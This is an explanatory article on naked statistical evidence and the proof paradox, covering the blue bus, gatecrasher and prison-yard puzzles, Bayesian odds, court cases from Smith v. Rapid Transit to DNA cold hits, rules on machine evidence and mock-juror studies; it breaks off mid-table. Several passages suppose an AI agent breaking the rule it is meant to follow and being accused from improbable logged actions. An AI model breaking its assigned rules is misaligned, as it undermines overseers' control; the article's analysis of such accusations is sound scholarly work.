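# Naked statistical evidence and accusing AI agents from the likelihood of their logged actions

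## The blue bus, the gatecrashers and the problem they pose

Naked (or bare) statistical evidence gives only the frequency of some property in a group to which the accused belongs. If most of the people in a room stole something, that is bare statistical evidence of theft against each of them. Common-law courts are generally unwilling to hold anyone liable on such evidence alone, and most philosophers who have written on the subject agree with the courts, even where the frequency makes liability more probable than the law seems to require. This problem is called the proof paradox. Legal scholars in the United States were already debating it around 1970, and since the end of that decade the debate has focused mostly on three imaginary cases.

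### The three cases

A bus knocks down a pedestrian at night and drives on. Of the 100 buses on the route, 80 are blue and belong to the Blue Bus Company, and 20 are red and belong to a rival. The victim could not make out the colour, and nobody else saw the accident. She sues the Blue Bus Company, and nobody disputes her injuries or the driver's negligence. On these facts, the probability that a blue bus hit her is 0.8. The case is a simplified version of *Smith v. Rapid Transit*, which a Massachusetts court decided in 1945.

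The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) uses the figure of 80 per cent, but published versions vary. Ross gives the company 75 per cent of the buses in *Recent work on the proof paradox* and 65 per cent elsewhere. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), uses taxis instead of buses and has Red Cab operate six out of every ten. *A Ride on the Blue Bus* (2001) distinguishes two versions of the facts. In one, the victim knows that the bus was blue, and the company owns 80 per cent of the blue buses. In the other, she knows only that it was a bus. Any share above one half raises the problem in a civil court, but a larger share makes it harder to attribute discomfort with holding the company liable to a narrow margin.

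The gatecrasher example comes from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). Cohen imagines a rodeo where 1,000 people are in the seats but only 499 have paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and no witness can say whether a given spectator, A, paid or climbed over the fence. Since 501 of the 1,000 did not pay, the probability that A did not pay is 0.501. Cohen thought it "manifestly unjust" that A should lose a lawsuit on that basis, when there was a 0.499 probability that A had paid. He also argued that the same reasoning would entitle the organisers to judgment against everyone else in the seats, so they could collect 1,000 admissions although 499 people had already paid.

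The prison yard case raises the same problem in criminal law. One hundred prisoners are exercising in a yard when 99 of them attack a guard, and no evidence shows which one took no part. The prosecutor charges one of the prisoners at random, and the probability that he is guilty is 0.99. The legal scholar Charles Nesson devised the case in 1979. In Shaviro's account, in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, Nesson's yard held 25 prisoners, one of whom hid in a shed, which would make the probability 0.96. Later writers mostly use one hundred.

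### How strong a case has to be

A standard of proof fixes how strong a case must be before a court makes a finding against someone. The law states its standards in words, and some courts have declined to define the strictest of them at all. Gardiner, in *Legal Burdens of Proof and Statistical Evidence*, lists the percentages that writers on evidence usually attach to them:

| Standard | Where it applies | Usual figure |
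|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | A brief stop and search (United States) | 10–50% |
| Probable cause | Arrest, indictment, fuller searches | 30–60% |
| Preponderance of the evidence | Civil and family courts | Over 50% |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Wills, libel, commitment to a mental institution | 65–75% |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Criminal conviction | 90–95% |

These figures are interpretations, and people disagree about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests 0.75 to 0.8 for clear and convincing evidence. Thomson reports a survey in which judges translated "beyond a reasonable doubt" into a probability. Almost a third answered 1, a standard hardly any real evidence could meet, and more than two thirds answered 0.95 or less.

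There is a principled way to arrive at a threshold, which starts from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the defendant is guilty. A conviction risks punishing an innocent person, with probability 1 − p. An acquittal risks freeing a guilty one, with probability p. Convicting then has the lower expected cost when

p / (1 − p) > cost of convicting an innocent person / cost of acquitting a guilty one.

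If a wrongful conviction is nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, p has to exceed 0.9. In a suit for money, the two mistakes look about equally bad, since either one wrongly costs a party money, so the threshold falls to 0.5. By this reasoning, the bus company and the spectator should both lose their cases, and the court should convict the prisoner.

### The witness, and how odds work

Now suppose the two companies run 50 buses each on the route, and a witness to the accident testifies that the bus was blue. Tests in similar light show that she names the right colour 80 per cent of the time, whether the bus is blue or red. A verdict for the victim based on this testimony seems much less troubling than one based on the fleet figures.

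To see how probable her testimony makes the accusation, it helps to work in odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so odds of 4 (or "4 to 1") correspond to a probability of 4/5. Prior odds are the odds before one takes some piece of evidence into account, and posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio connects them. It is the probability of the evidence if the accusation is true, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the accusation is false. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then takes a simple form:

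posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds.

With equal fleets, the prior odds that the bus was blue are 50 to 50, or 1. The witness says "blue" with probability 0.8 if the bus was blue and 0.2 if it was red, so the likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The posterior odds are therefore 4 × 1 = 4, which means the probability that the bus was blue is 0.8. Counting cases gives the same answer. In 100 such accidents, she would call 40 of the 50 blue buses blue and 10 of the 50 red buses blue, so 40 of her 50 reports of a blue bus would be correct.

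The original case has no witness, and the fleet sizes alone give odds of 80 to 20, which is again 4 to 1. So the two cases give the same probability.

This result depends on the fleets being equal. With unequal fleets, the report of a witness who is right 80 per cent of the time can be more or less than 80 per cent probable. If only 20 of the 100 buses were blue, the prior odds would be 1 to 4, her report would raise them to 1 to 1, and the probability of a blue bus would be 0.5. On the route where 80 buses are blue, her report would raise the odds from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1, a probability of about 0.94. Her likelihood ratio is 4 in every case because it measures only what her report adds to the prior odds.

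Confusing the two quantities is a common mistake in court. Lawyers call it the prosecutor's fallacy, which means mistaking the probability of the evidence given innocence for the probability of innocence given the evidence. Suppose that blood from a crime scene matches the defendant's, and that 5 per cent of people unconnected with the crime would match by chance. If the prior probability that the defendant is the source was 0.01, the prior odds were 1 to 99, and a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.05 = 20 raises them to 20 to 99. The probability that the defendant is the source is then about 0.17, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works out, rather than the 95 per cent that someone committing the fallacy would infer.

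### Three claims that cannot all be true

With this in hand one can state the puzzle fairly exactly. Each of the following claims is plausible by itself:

1. Evidence proves an accusation when it makes the accusation more probable than the threshold that the standard of proof sets.
2. In the three cases, the statistics make the accusation more probable than that threshold.
3. In the three cases, the statistics do not prove the accusation.

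Claims 1 and 2 together imply that the statistics do prove the accusation, so at least one of the three has to go.

Reading "more likely than not" as a probability above 0.8 does not help much, because it rules out the witness's testimony, which also yields 0.8, along with the fleet figures. In other versions of the comparison, the statistics give the higher probability. Gardiner compares a taxi company that has 75 per cent of the market with a witness who is right 70 per cent of the time when the fleets are equal, and the witness still seems the better ground for liability. Nesson noticed something similar about his prisoners, in a passage that Harvard Wiki's *Prison Yard* reprints. If the yard had held only two prisoners, the numerical case against either would have been far weaker, but a court might have let a jury hear it with some additional circumstantial evidence.

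Thomson concluded that whatever people find missing from the bare statistics, it cannot be a higher probability, because the statistics already provide more than the standard seems to require. She thought it was "a very hard question" why supplying what is missing should make people more willing to impose liability.

Some writers give up claim 3 and accept that the statistics prove the case. Shaviro argues that if 80 per cent is the only reasonable estimate, a verdict for the pedestrian minimises the risk of an unjust result. In every 100 such suits, finding against the company each time would be wrong about 20 times, and finding for it each time would be wrong about 80 times. This is a minority view, but the arithmetic is sound, and anyone who rejects the conclusion needs to explain what outweighs the lower risk of error.

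The 1,000 admissions at the rodeo prove less than Cohen wanted, which weakens them as a reply to Shaviro. The organisers collect too much only because courts award everything or nothing. *A Ride on the Blue Bus* points out that a statistician would have each spectator pay in proportion to the probability that he cheated. If each of the 1,000 paid 0.501 of the price, the organisers would recover 501 admissions, which is exactly what they lost. Some injustice would remain, because the 499 who had already paid would be charged about half the price again for other people's cheating. But verdicts based on other kinds of evidence can be mistaken too. Of 100 verdicts that relied on witnesses like the one above, about 20 would be wrong. The rodeo is unusual because everyone knows in advance exactly how many of the 1,000 verdicts would be wrong.

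Claim 2 also has critics. In *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification*, the law professor Frederick Schauer (2021) objects that courts start from a particular wrongful act and ask whether this person did it, rather than starting from a person and asking whether he did something wrong. The rodeo had 501 fraudulent entries, each at its own moment, and the chance that A was responsible for any particular one is 1 in 1,000. In the prison case, a prisoner on trial for inflicting one particular knife wound is only 1 per cent likely to have inflicted it. The objection seems weaker there, because a prosecutor might try to charge participation in a joint attack as a single offence, though Schauer would still ask what each man did.

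The objection leaves much of the puzzle unsolved. Schauer grants that it does not apply to the blue bus case, which involves one accident and one bus. It also does not apply to a criminal case of Thomson's, in which two men, each acting alone, fire at a third. Tice fires 95 pellets and Simonson fires five, and a single pellet kills the victim. The fatal shot is a specific act, and the probability that Tice fired it is 0.95, but convicting him of murder on that ground still seems wrong.

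It is also not obvious that courts should always require proof of a particular act. Schauer describes a driver who covers 130 miles in 105 minutes on a road with a 65 mph speed limit. She averaged a little over 74 mph, so she must have been speeding somewhere, even if nobody knows where. Schauer suspects that most people would let the state prosecute her without identifying the place.

Most writers instead give up claim 1 or add a condition to it, and try to identify what proof requires besides a high probability.

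### What makes evidence statistical

Numbers alone don't set the suspect kind of evidence apart. The witness's testimony comes with a number too, found by counting how often she was right in a series of tests. Without the tests, a jury would rely on its rough sense of how often people see colours correctly at night, which is also a frequency, though a vaguer one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the general worry that any evidence puts the accused in a class with others, such as people with certain facial features or people who were in a certain place. Ross notes that even a DNA match comes to court as a statistical estimate, because there is always a small chance that a stranger's profile would match.

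Evidence can be suspect in the same way even when it contains no figures. "Most of the people in those seats climbed the fence" is no better a reason to fine A than "501 of the 1,000" is. For this reason, *A Ride on the Blue Bus* treats the problem as one about generalisation, and compares it to laws that restrict every pit bull because pit bulls are more often dangerous than other dogs. Conversely, Thomson argues that figures can sometimes provide the kind of evidence that the bus case lacks. Suppose that an employer rejects a job applicant, and that the racial make-up of its workforce differs widely from that of the local population. The figures suggest that the employer intends to discriminate, and that intention would explain both the figures and the rejection.

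Another proposal is based on what the evidence is about. The Harvard web page Lessons from Woburn observes that one can accept that a blue bus probably injured the plaintiff and still hesitate to say that a blue bus injured her, since the evidence seems to concern a class of accidents and not this one. That is close to how people feel about the case. But inferring that the bus was blue from a witness's report also relies on a class, the class of her reports, and somebody still has to explain why only the class of accidents makes the evidence suspect.

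The bus case lacks what lawyers call individualised evidence, meaning evidence that bears on what this particular defendant did. Naming it doesn't explain what the statistical evidence is missing, and the rival solutions to the puzzle are largely attempts to supply that explanation.

The same question arises when someone accuses an AI agent of breaking the rule it is supposed to follow because the actions in its log are very improbable under that rule. The accusation relies entirely on probabilities, like the case against the bus company, but the log is a record of what this particular agent did, like the witness's testimony. Which similarity matters depends on what is wrong with bare statistics.

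## What courts have done with bare statistics

The American decisions best known for refusing to rely on statistics contain almost no statistics. In the earliest, from Maine, a train struck and killed Edwin Day at a crossing while he was driving a horse-drawn hay rack. Maine law required the plaintiff, who sued for his estate, to prove that Day had taken care, and no witness had seen him look or listen for a train. She argued that he had good reason to think the line was clear, because railway workers had taken a hand-car over the crossing shortly before, in the direction the train later came from. The hand-car could not leave the line for nearly 1,000 feet, so anyone who saw it could assume that no train was close. But Day was then about 500 feet from the crossing, driving parallel to the track, and nothing showed that he had noticed the hand-car.

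The jury found for the plaintiff, but the state's highest court set the verdict aside. Emery (1902) wrote the court's opinion in *Day v. Boston & Maine Railroad*. He accepted that Day had perhaps more likely than not seen the hand-car, but held that a plaintiff must offer something other than "a majority of chances". He compared the case to a throw of dice, writing that the odds against sixes are no evidence that a given throw came out some other way, and that the slightest real evidence of sixes would outweigh those odds.

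That last claim is arithmetically wrong. The odds on a double six are 1 to 35. A report that is four times as likely if the dice landed on a double six as if they did not raises the odds only to 4 to 35, a probability of about 0.10. Emery was presumably describing what a court may rely on rather than how probable the throw is. His only reason for the difference was that the actual result would remain unknown without further evidence.

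### The real bus case and the yellow truck

*Smith v. Rapid Transit*, the case behind the blue bus example, involved no blue buses or fleet percentages. At about one in the morning on 6 February 1941, Betty Smith was driving along Main Street in Winthrop, Massachusetts, when an oncoming bus forced her to the right and she hit a parked car. She could describe the bus only as a "great big, long, wide affair". Rapid Transit held the only franchise for a bus line on Main Street, and its timetable had a bus leaving Winthrop Highlands at 12:45 for a thirty-minute trip along that street. Smith was driving toward Winthrop Highlands, so that bus would have been coming toward her.

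The trial judge directed a verdict for the company, deciding the case without letting the jury consider it. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit Inc*, Spalding (1945) upheld that decision on behalf of the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court. He noted that a private or chartered bus could have been using the street, and granted only that the mathematical chances "perhaps" somewhat favoured Smith's claim. He added that proof by a preponderance of the evidence requires "actual belief" in the mind of whoever decides the facts. He borrowed an example from an earlier case. Even if manufacturers made more coloured cars than black ones this year, that would not justify finding that a particular undescribed car was coloured.

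Spalding may have meant that the evidence was weak, since nobody had estimated how many chartered buses used Main Street at that hour, or that no probability, however high, could replace belief. The textbook version supplies a figure of 80 per cent, which rules out the first reading and makes the decision look like a firmer rejection of statistics than it was. *A Ride on the Blue Bus* also says the court asked for "direct" evidence, but the opinion contains no such demand. Courts routinely accept circumstantial evidence, and Spalding cited several cases in which plaintiffs had identified a vehicle well enough to go to a jury.

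A later case from Michigan is much closer to the textbook bus problem, and almost exactly matches the version in which the victim knows that the bus was blue. In November 1974 a sheet of ice slid off a passing truck and shattered the windshield of a Volkswagen, and Joyce Kaminsky lost her right eye. Witnesses could say only that the truck was yellow and carried the Hertz logo. Both sides agreed that Hertz owned about 90 per cent of such trucks. The others belonged to licensees, franchisees, or buyers to whom Hertz had sold trucks without removing the logo.

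The trial court gave judgment for Hertz because it thought any verdict for the Kaminskys would be guesswork. In *Kaminsky v. Hertz Corp* (Holbrook, 1979), the Michigan Court of Appeals reversed that judgment and sent the case back. The ruling created a rebuttable presumption that Hertz owned or controlled the truck. Hertz now had to produce evidence to the contrary, and a jury would decide whether that evidence was good enough. The presumption did not make Hertz liable, and the Kaminskys still had to prove their case overall.

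Holbrook relied on the 90 per cent figure, but he also had other reasons. He thought that a company that advertises its name on trucks should be held responsible for them, and that Hertz could check its business records and daily logs in a way that an injured motorist could not. There was also a little evidence about this particular truck. A couple who followed it for about two miles saw no name on it except Hertz, and state law required heavy vehicles to display their registered owner's name in letters at least three inches high. The appeal court therefore let a frequency supply much of the proof, but its decision does not show that 90 per cent is enough by itself.

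### Two criminal cases

In *People v. Collins* (1968), the best-known American decision on probability in a criminal trial, the trouble was mostly with the numbers themselves. A woman with a blond ponytail had robbed Juanita Brooks in a Los Angeles alley and left in a partly yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and moustache. Police arrested Malcolm and Janet Collins, who roughly fitted the description. At the trial, the prosecutor asked a mathematics instructor to explain that one finds the probability of several independent events occurring together by multiplying their separate probabilities. The prosecutor then suggested some figures:

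| Characteristic | Suggested frequency |
|---|---|
| Partly yellow car | 1 in 10 |
| Man with a moustache | 1 in 4 |
| Woman with a ponytail | 1 in 10 |
| Woman with blond hair | 1 in 3 |
| Black man with a beard | 1 in 10 |
| Interracial couple in a car | 1 in 1,000 |

Multiplied together, these give 1 in 12 million. The jury convicted both defendants, and the California Supreme Court reversed Malcolm Collins's conviction on appeal.

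The court found no evidence for any of the six figures. Multiplying them was also wrong because the characteristics were not independent. For example, many men with beards also have moustaches. Even if the product had been correct, treating it as the chance that the defendants were innocent would have been the prosecutor's fallacy, since another couple who fitted the description could have committed the robbery.

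The court worked this last point out in an appendix. Suppose that 12 million couples could have been in the area and that each has a 1 in 12 million chance of fitting the description. On average one couple will fit. The probability that none does is about 0.37, that exactly one does is also about 0.37, and that two or more do is about 0.26. Brooks's robbers show that at least one such couple exists. Given that, the probability that there is another is 0.26 / 0.63, or a little over 40 per cent. The 1 in 12 million figure was therefore compatible with a large chance that the police had arrested the wrong couple, even though it sounded like near certainty of guilt. The judges said they saw no general conflict between mathematics and the law of evidence, so the case is a precedent against faulty statistics more than against relying on statistics alone.

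*United States v. Shonubi* is a better test of attitudes to bare statistics because the numbers were much better. Customs officers at Kennedy Airport caught Charles Shonubi in December 1991 with 427.4 grams of heroin in balloons he had swallowed. Other evidence showed he had made seven earlier smuggling trips, but nobody knew how much he had carried on them. His sentence depended on the total for all eight trips. The trial judge, Jack Weinstein, first multiplied 427.4 grams by eight to get about 3,419 grams, and sentenced him to 151 months in prison. A federal appeals court rejected this calculation in 1993 and asked for "specific evidence" of the earlier amounts, such as drug records, admissions or live testimony.

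Weinstein resentenced Shonubi in 1995. He had customs data on 117 other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport after swallowing heroin. A statistical expert repeatedly drew seven amounts from these data and added them up, and in 99 per cent of the simulations the total exceeded about 2,090 grams. Weinstein found that Shonubi had carried between 1,000 and 3,000 grams in total and imposed the same 151-month sentence. In 1997 the appeals court reversed him again, because figures about other smugglers were not specific evidence of what Shonubi had carried. It ordered a sentence based on the 427.4 grams alone, and Shonubi received 97 months.

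The usual standard for facts at sentencing was a preponderance of the evidence, which an estimate of 99 per cent would easily meet if the simulation was sound. It is therefore hard to explain *Shonubi* by saying that the probability was too low. But the appeals court thought that facts which greatly lengthen a sentence need more rigorous proof than other facts do. The estimate is also open to doubt, because smugglers who get caught may not carry typical amounts, and Nigerians arrested at Kennedy may not have been the right group to compare him with.

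### Market-share liability

Courts have been more willing to use frequencies to decide how much each of several companies should pay. Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage and that caused cancer in some of their daughters. The daughters fell ill many years later, and few could find out which of around 200 manufacturers had made the pills their mothers took. A trial court dismissed Sindell's suit because she could not name the right company, but the California Supreme Court revived it by four votes to three in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980).

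Under the rule in *Sindell*, the plaintiff must sue companies that together sold a substantial share of the drug. Each company can then try to prove that it could not have made the pills in question. A company that fails pays a percentage of the damages equal to its market share. If the damages are $1 million, a company with 20 per cent of the market pays $200,000. If many daughters sue, each company ends up paying roughly for the harm its own pills did, even though nobody finds out which company harmed which plaintiff.

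This resembles the remedy that *A Ride on the Blue Bus* attributes to the statistician, under which the bus company would pay $800 of a $1,000 loss. But the DES plaintiffs alleged that every manufacturer had wrongly sold the same dangerous drug, so the market shares divided the damages among companies that were all at fault. In the bus case, only one driver was at fault, and the fleet figures would have to establish which company employed him.

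New York's highest court took market-share liability further in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989). It used shares of the national market and refused to let a company escape liability by proving that the plaintiff's mother had taken another company's pills. Companies paid for the risk they had created for the public, whether or not they had caused the particular injury. Other states refused to follow New York. The Illinois Supreme Court rejected market-share liability altogether in 1990, and courts that have accepted it have seldom applied it to products other than DES.

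### Cold hits

DNA evidence raises the problem again in criminal law. A laboratory reports a random match probability, which is the chance that a random unrelated person would have the same profile as the crime scene sample. When police already have a suspect for other reasons, a match adds to those reasons. In a cold hit, they find the suspect by searching a DNA database, so at first the match is the only evidence against him.

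Defendants in the United States have argued that a database search weakens the evidence, since searching enough profiles will eventually produce a match by chance. In *People v. Nelson* (2008), a database search had linked Dennis Nelson to a 1976 murder. The California Supreme Court held that the jury could still hear the ordinary random match probability, which was 1 in 950 sextillion among African Americans, because only the defendant was on trial, not the database. The District of Columbia's highest court had reached a similar result in *United States v. Jenkins* (2005), and left the jury to weigh disagreements about how to present the numbers.

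The argument hardly matters for a probability as small as Nelson's, because even a search of everyone alive would almost certainly produce no chance match between unrelated people. It mattered a good deal for John Puckett, whom a San Francisco jury convicted in 2008 of a 1972 murder. Police had found him by searching a database of about 338,000 profiles, and because the old sample had degraded, the random match probability was as high as 1 in 1.1 million. If the real source was not in the database, such a search would produce about 0.3 chance matches on average (338,000 / 1,100,000). The judge did not let the jury hear the defence's version of this figure, which was 1 in 3.

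Neither number is the probability that Puckett was innocent. Calculating that probability requires knowing how many other people could have left the sample. Suppose that two million men could have, that each was equally likely to be the source before the search, and that everyone in the database was among them. The search ruled out the other 338,000 or so men in the database. Of the remaining 1.66 million, about 1.5 would be expected to match by chance. The odds that Puckett was the source would then be 1 to 1.5, a probability of 0.4. Ruling out the others in the database slightly raises this probability, but the match alone still falls well short of proof. The jury also heard about sexual assaults that Puckett had committed in the 1970s, so the conviction did not rest on DNA alone.

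*Nelson* and *Jenkins* settle what a jury may hear about a match. English judges have addressed more directly whether a match is enough to convict. In *R v Doheny and Adams* (1996), the Court of Appeal gave the example of a profile shared by one man in a million. About 26 men in the United Kingdom would have it, so if the only other thing known about the defendant is that he was in the country, the probability that he is the criminal is 1 in 26. The court wanted experts to present matches this way so that juries would not commit the prosecutor's fallacy.

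As DNA match probabilities became smaller, the English courts became more willing to accept a match as the whole prosecution case. Denis Adams was convicted of rape on a DNA match with an estimated match probability of 1 in 200 million, although the victim had said that he did not look like her attacker and his girlfriend gave him an alibi. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction because of the judge's directions to the jury, but upheld a second conviction after a retrial. It also strongly discouraged explaining Bayes' theorem to jurors, as a defence expert had tried to do, although the theorem would have shown them how to combine the match with the evidence in Adams's favour.

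Where the police found the DNA has mattered as much as the match probability. In *R v Grant* (2008), the court quashed a robbery conviction that depended on DNA from a balaclava, because the match showed only that Grant had worn it at some time. In *R v FNC* (2015), the DNA came from semen that an attacker had left on a woman's clothing, and the court held that a match of 1 in a billion was enough on its own for a case to go to the jury. *R v Tsekiri* (2017) extended this to DNA on the door handle of a robbed woman's car. The court upheld the conviction and listed matters to consider in future cases, including whether the object was movable, whether the defendant had any connection with the area and whether he had offered another explanation. English law does not require other evidence to support a match, but a prosecutor with only a match needs one that connects the defendant to the crime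 as well as to an object.

### Machine output and complex products

Rules about machine evidence govern whether a court admits a computer's conclusion, which the court has to decide before anyone asks whether that conclusion proves an accusation. In American federal courts, Rule 702 requires an expert witness to use reliable methods, and this covers any AI system that the expert relies on. Problems arise when nobody testifies as an expert. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reprints an example from the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who says that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator.

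Proposed Rule 707 was meant to close this gap. The judiciary's committee on evidence rules voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish a draft, with the Department of Justice dissenting, according to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. After mixed public comments, the committee rewrote the draft in May 2026 but decided not to put it forward. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out the new version. Anyone offering an AI system's output without an expert would have to show that the output rested on sufficient data and on reliable methods reliably applied, and would ordinarily need an expert to show this. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. Judges should usually exclude results if nobody can explain how the system reached them, but a party could overcome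 this by having an expert describe the system's training and by showing a low error rate.

The committee was thus willing to accept a frequency in place of an explanation. That frequency is how often the system is right, which is also what the tests of the witness measured in the bus case, rather than how often people like the defendant do wrong. Suppose someone accused an AI agent by offering a program's calculation of how improbable the agent's log was under the rule it claimed to follow. If the program counted as AI, the draft might apply to that calculation, and the court would then have to decide whether the program was reliable. The draft would not settle whether a reliable calculation was enough to find against the agent.

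The draft may never become law. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) describes hearings in Boston in October 2026 where the invited experts had trouble distinguishing AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. By early November, officials were moving toward shelving the project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that even if they revive it, no version could take effect for more than three years.

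European legislators have gone further, though only for compensation claims against manufacturers. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Under Article 10, an injured person must still prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. But courts must presume a defect in three situations, which Mondaq's *Defective by Design* lists: the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence, the product does not meet a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent that kind of harm, or an obvious malfunction in normal use causes the damage. Courts must also presume that an established defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of such defects.

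Another presumption is closer to the bus problem. It applies when a claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving the defect or the causal link, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity. Chambers' *The New Product Liability Directive* explains that the claimant then needs to show only that the defect or the link is likely, and the court must presume it unless the manufacturer rebuts the presumption. Article 10 does not expressly bar the claimant from using statistics about similar products to show this, but courts have yet to decide whether such statistics could be enough alone.

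The EU's Court of Justice had already accepted something like a group accusation under the previous directive. In a 2015 case about pacemakers and implanted defibrillators made by companies that Boston Scientific had acquired, it held that when a production series has a potential defect, a court may treat any device in the series as defective without evidence that the particular device was faulty. In product law, a pacemaker with an abnormally high risk of failure is already defective, even if it would never have failed, because it is less safe than patients are entitled to expect. A finding that a particular agent broke its rule on a particular occasion is different, because an agent can have a high risk of breaking a rule and still not break it.

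The courts in these cases were generally reluctant to rely on statistics alone, but they made exceptions and followed no uniform rule. The size of the probability does not explain which cases succeeded, since the Michigan court let a 90 per cent probability go to a jury and the federal appeals court rejected a 99 per cent probability for Shonubi's earlier trips. Access to better evidence explains some of the decisions. Hertz had records that the Kaminskys could not see, and the DES daughters could not have found the missing proof. But on that reasoning Betty Smith should have reached a jury too, because Rapid Transit was much better placed than she was to find out where its 12:45 bus had been.

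## What experiments show about verdicts on bare statistics

Psychologists can test whether ordinary people share the courts' reluctance by holding the probability fixed and changing only the kind of evidence. Gary Wells was the first to do this, in *Naked Statistical Evidence of Liability* (1992). His mock jurors read about Mrs Prob, a colour-blind woman suing the Blue Bus Company because a bus ran over her dog. The only other buses on the road belong to the Grey Bus Company.

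One group learned that the Blue Bus Company accounts for 80 per cent of the bus traffic on the road. Another group read the testimony of an attendant at a weigh station about ten minutes' drive away, who had logged a blue bus ten minutes before the accident. His log entries were right 80 per cent of the time. On average, both groups put the probability that a blue bus hit the dog at about 80 per cent. But only 8.2 per cent of those with the traffic figures found the company liable, compared with 67.1 per cent of those with the log entry. Judges were reluctant too, according to Friedman and Turri (2015), in *Is Probabilistic Evidence a Source of Knowledge?*

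Wells's participants used the traffic figures in their probability estimates but then declined to act on them. This differs from the familiar finding that people neglect background frequencies when they estimate probabilities. It also means the participants can't have been following the rule of finding against a defendant whenever the probability exceeds the threshold.

Wells also tried a second pair of stories, in which an official compares a print of the tyre tracks on the dog with all ten buses that each company owns. In one version, the tracks match 80 per cent of the blue buses and 20 per cent of the grey ones. In the other, the official uses a matching technique that is right 80 per cent of the time, and testifies that he believes a blue bus killed the dog. As before, the probability estimates were about the same for both versions, but far more people found the blue bus company liable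 in the second.

The tyre-track result is more puzzling. The traffic figures give prior odds of 4 to 1 but a likelihood ratio of 1, because the traffic would have been the same whichever company's bus hit the dog. In the tyre-track case the fleets are equal, so the prior odds are 1 to 1 if they use the road equally. A blue bus would leave tracks of that type with probability 0.8 and a grey bus with probability 0.2, so the likelihood ratio is 4, the same as for the attendant's log entry. The tracks also come from the accident itself, whereas the attendant saw a bus somewhere else ten minutes earlier. Anyone who wanted a trace of the actual event should therefore have preferred the tracks to the log entry. Perhaps participants took "80 per cent of the blue buses" as one more fact about the fleet.

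### Why mock jurors hold back

Wells suggested that people use what he called fact-to-evidence reasoning, in which they give weight to evidence only if it would be mistaken if the accusation were false. If the bus was grey, the attendant's entry was wrong, and so was the official's belief. But the traffic figures are correct either way, and so is a report of which buses the tracks match.

In *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence*, Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé (1999) named the gap between probability and verdict the Wells effect and tested several other explanations for it. One was that people like to base their beliefs on another person's, so they added a version in which a computer program concluded that a blue bus was responsible. Participants found the company liable 30 per cent of the time on the tracks alone, 60 per cent when the official drew the conclusion and 54 per cent when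 the program did. The last two figures did not differ significantly, so the increase does not seem to require a human witness.

Jurors' verdicts might still depend on whether someone or something draws the conclusion for them. The first experiment supported this idea, but *The Effects of Low versus High Cognitive Load on Judgments of Probability and Verdict* (Tripp, 2010) reports that in the second, it made no significant difference whether witnesses stated a conclusion.

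The most consistently supported explanation was that jurors hold back when they can easily imagine the defendant being innocent. Niedermeier and his colleagues compared two kinds of match between tyre tracks and buses. In the full-match version, the tracks perfectly matched eight of the ten blue buses and two of the ten grey ones. In the partial-match version, they were an 80 per cent match for one blue bus and a 20 per cent match for one grey bus. Participants found it easier to imagine a grey bus hitting the dog in the full-match version, where two grey buses fitted the tracks exactly. In that version, 25 per cent found the Blue Bus Company liable, against 47 per cent in the partial-match version.

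Fact-to-evidence reasoning doesn't easily explain this result, because both reports would be correct whichever bus had hit the dog. But ease of imagining explained only part of the difference in verdicts. Tripp also describes a study that Sykes and Johnson published in the same year, on how surprised people would be to learn that the less probable company was responsible. Surprise helped to explain the verdicts when a witness said he believed a blue bus had killed the dog, but not when participants were given only probabilities.

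Arkes, Shoots-Reinhard and Mayes ran five experiments for *Disjunction Between Probability and Verdict in Juror Decision Making* (2012) and concluded that probability is one of several things that determine a verdict. When they made the evidence more or less informative, participants' probability estimates changed, and this accounted for the change in their verdicts. Other changes to the evidence affected only the verdicts. In one experiment they added a witness whose testimony was worthless as evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1. This witness named either the company named by a reliable witness or the other company. Participants correctly left their probability estimates unchanged, but the testimony still influenced their verdicts.

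Participants in several of these experiments also rated how strongly they agreed that it is unfair to blame the company without proof that it hit the dog, however likely it is that it did. Those who agreed more strongly were more likely to find for the company. This suggests that some people refuse on principle to blame the company, though they may have adopted the principle afterwards to justify a verdict they had already given.

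### How well the effect replicates

Arkes supervised Tripp's study, which was an undergraduate thesis. Of the 152 psychology students who took part, 38 failed a quiz on what "preponderance of the evidence" means just after reading the definition. Tripp excluded them and another 22 who failed a memory task, leaving 92. Across all her versions of the case, 44 per cent of those who read about the weigh attendant found the company liable, compared with 24 per cent of those who read about the tracks.

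Seok and Kim's South Korean study, *Confirming the Wells Effect in Verdict Judgements and the Influence of the Perceived Risk of Verdict Error* (2013), replaced the dog with a student's laptop. They tested 46 students and excluded 17 who misunderstood the standard of proof. The table compares their results with the earlier ones but omits Tripp's versions with weaker evidence. Her liability figures are averages of the two groups described below.

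| Study | Evidence | Average probability | Found company liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wells | Tracks alone | 60–70% | 10–20% |
| Wells | Official's belief | 60–70% | 60–70% |
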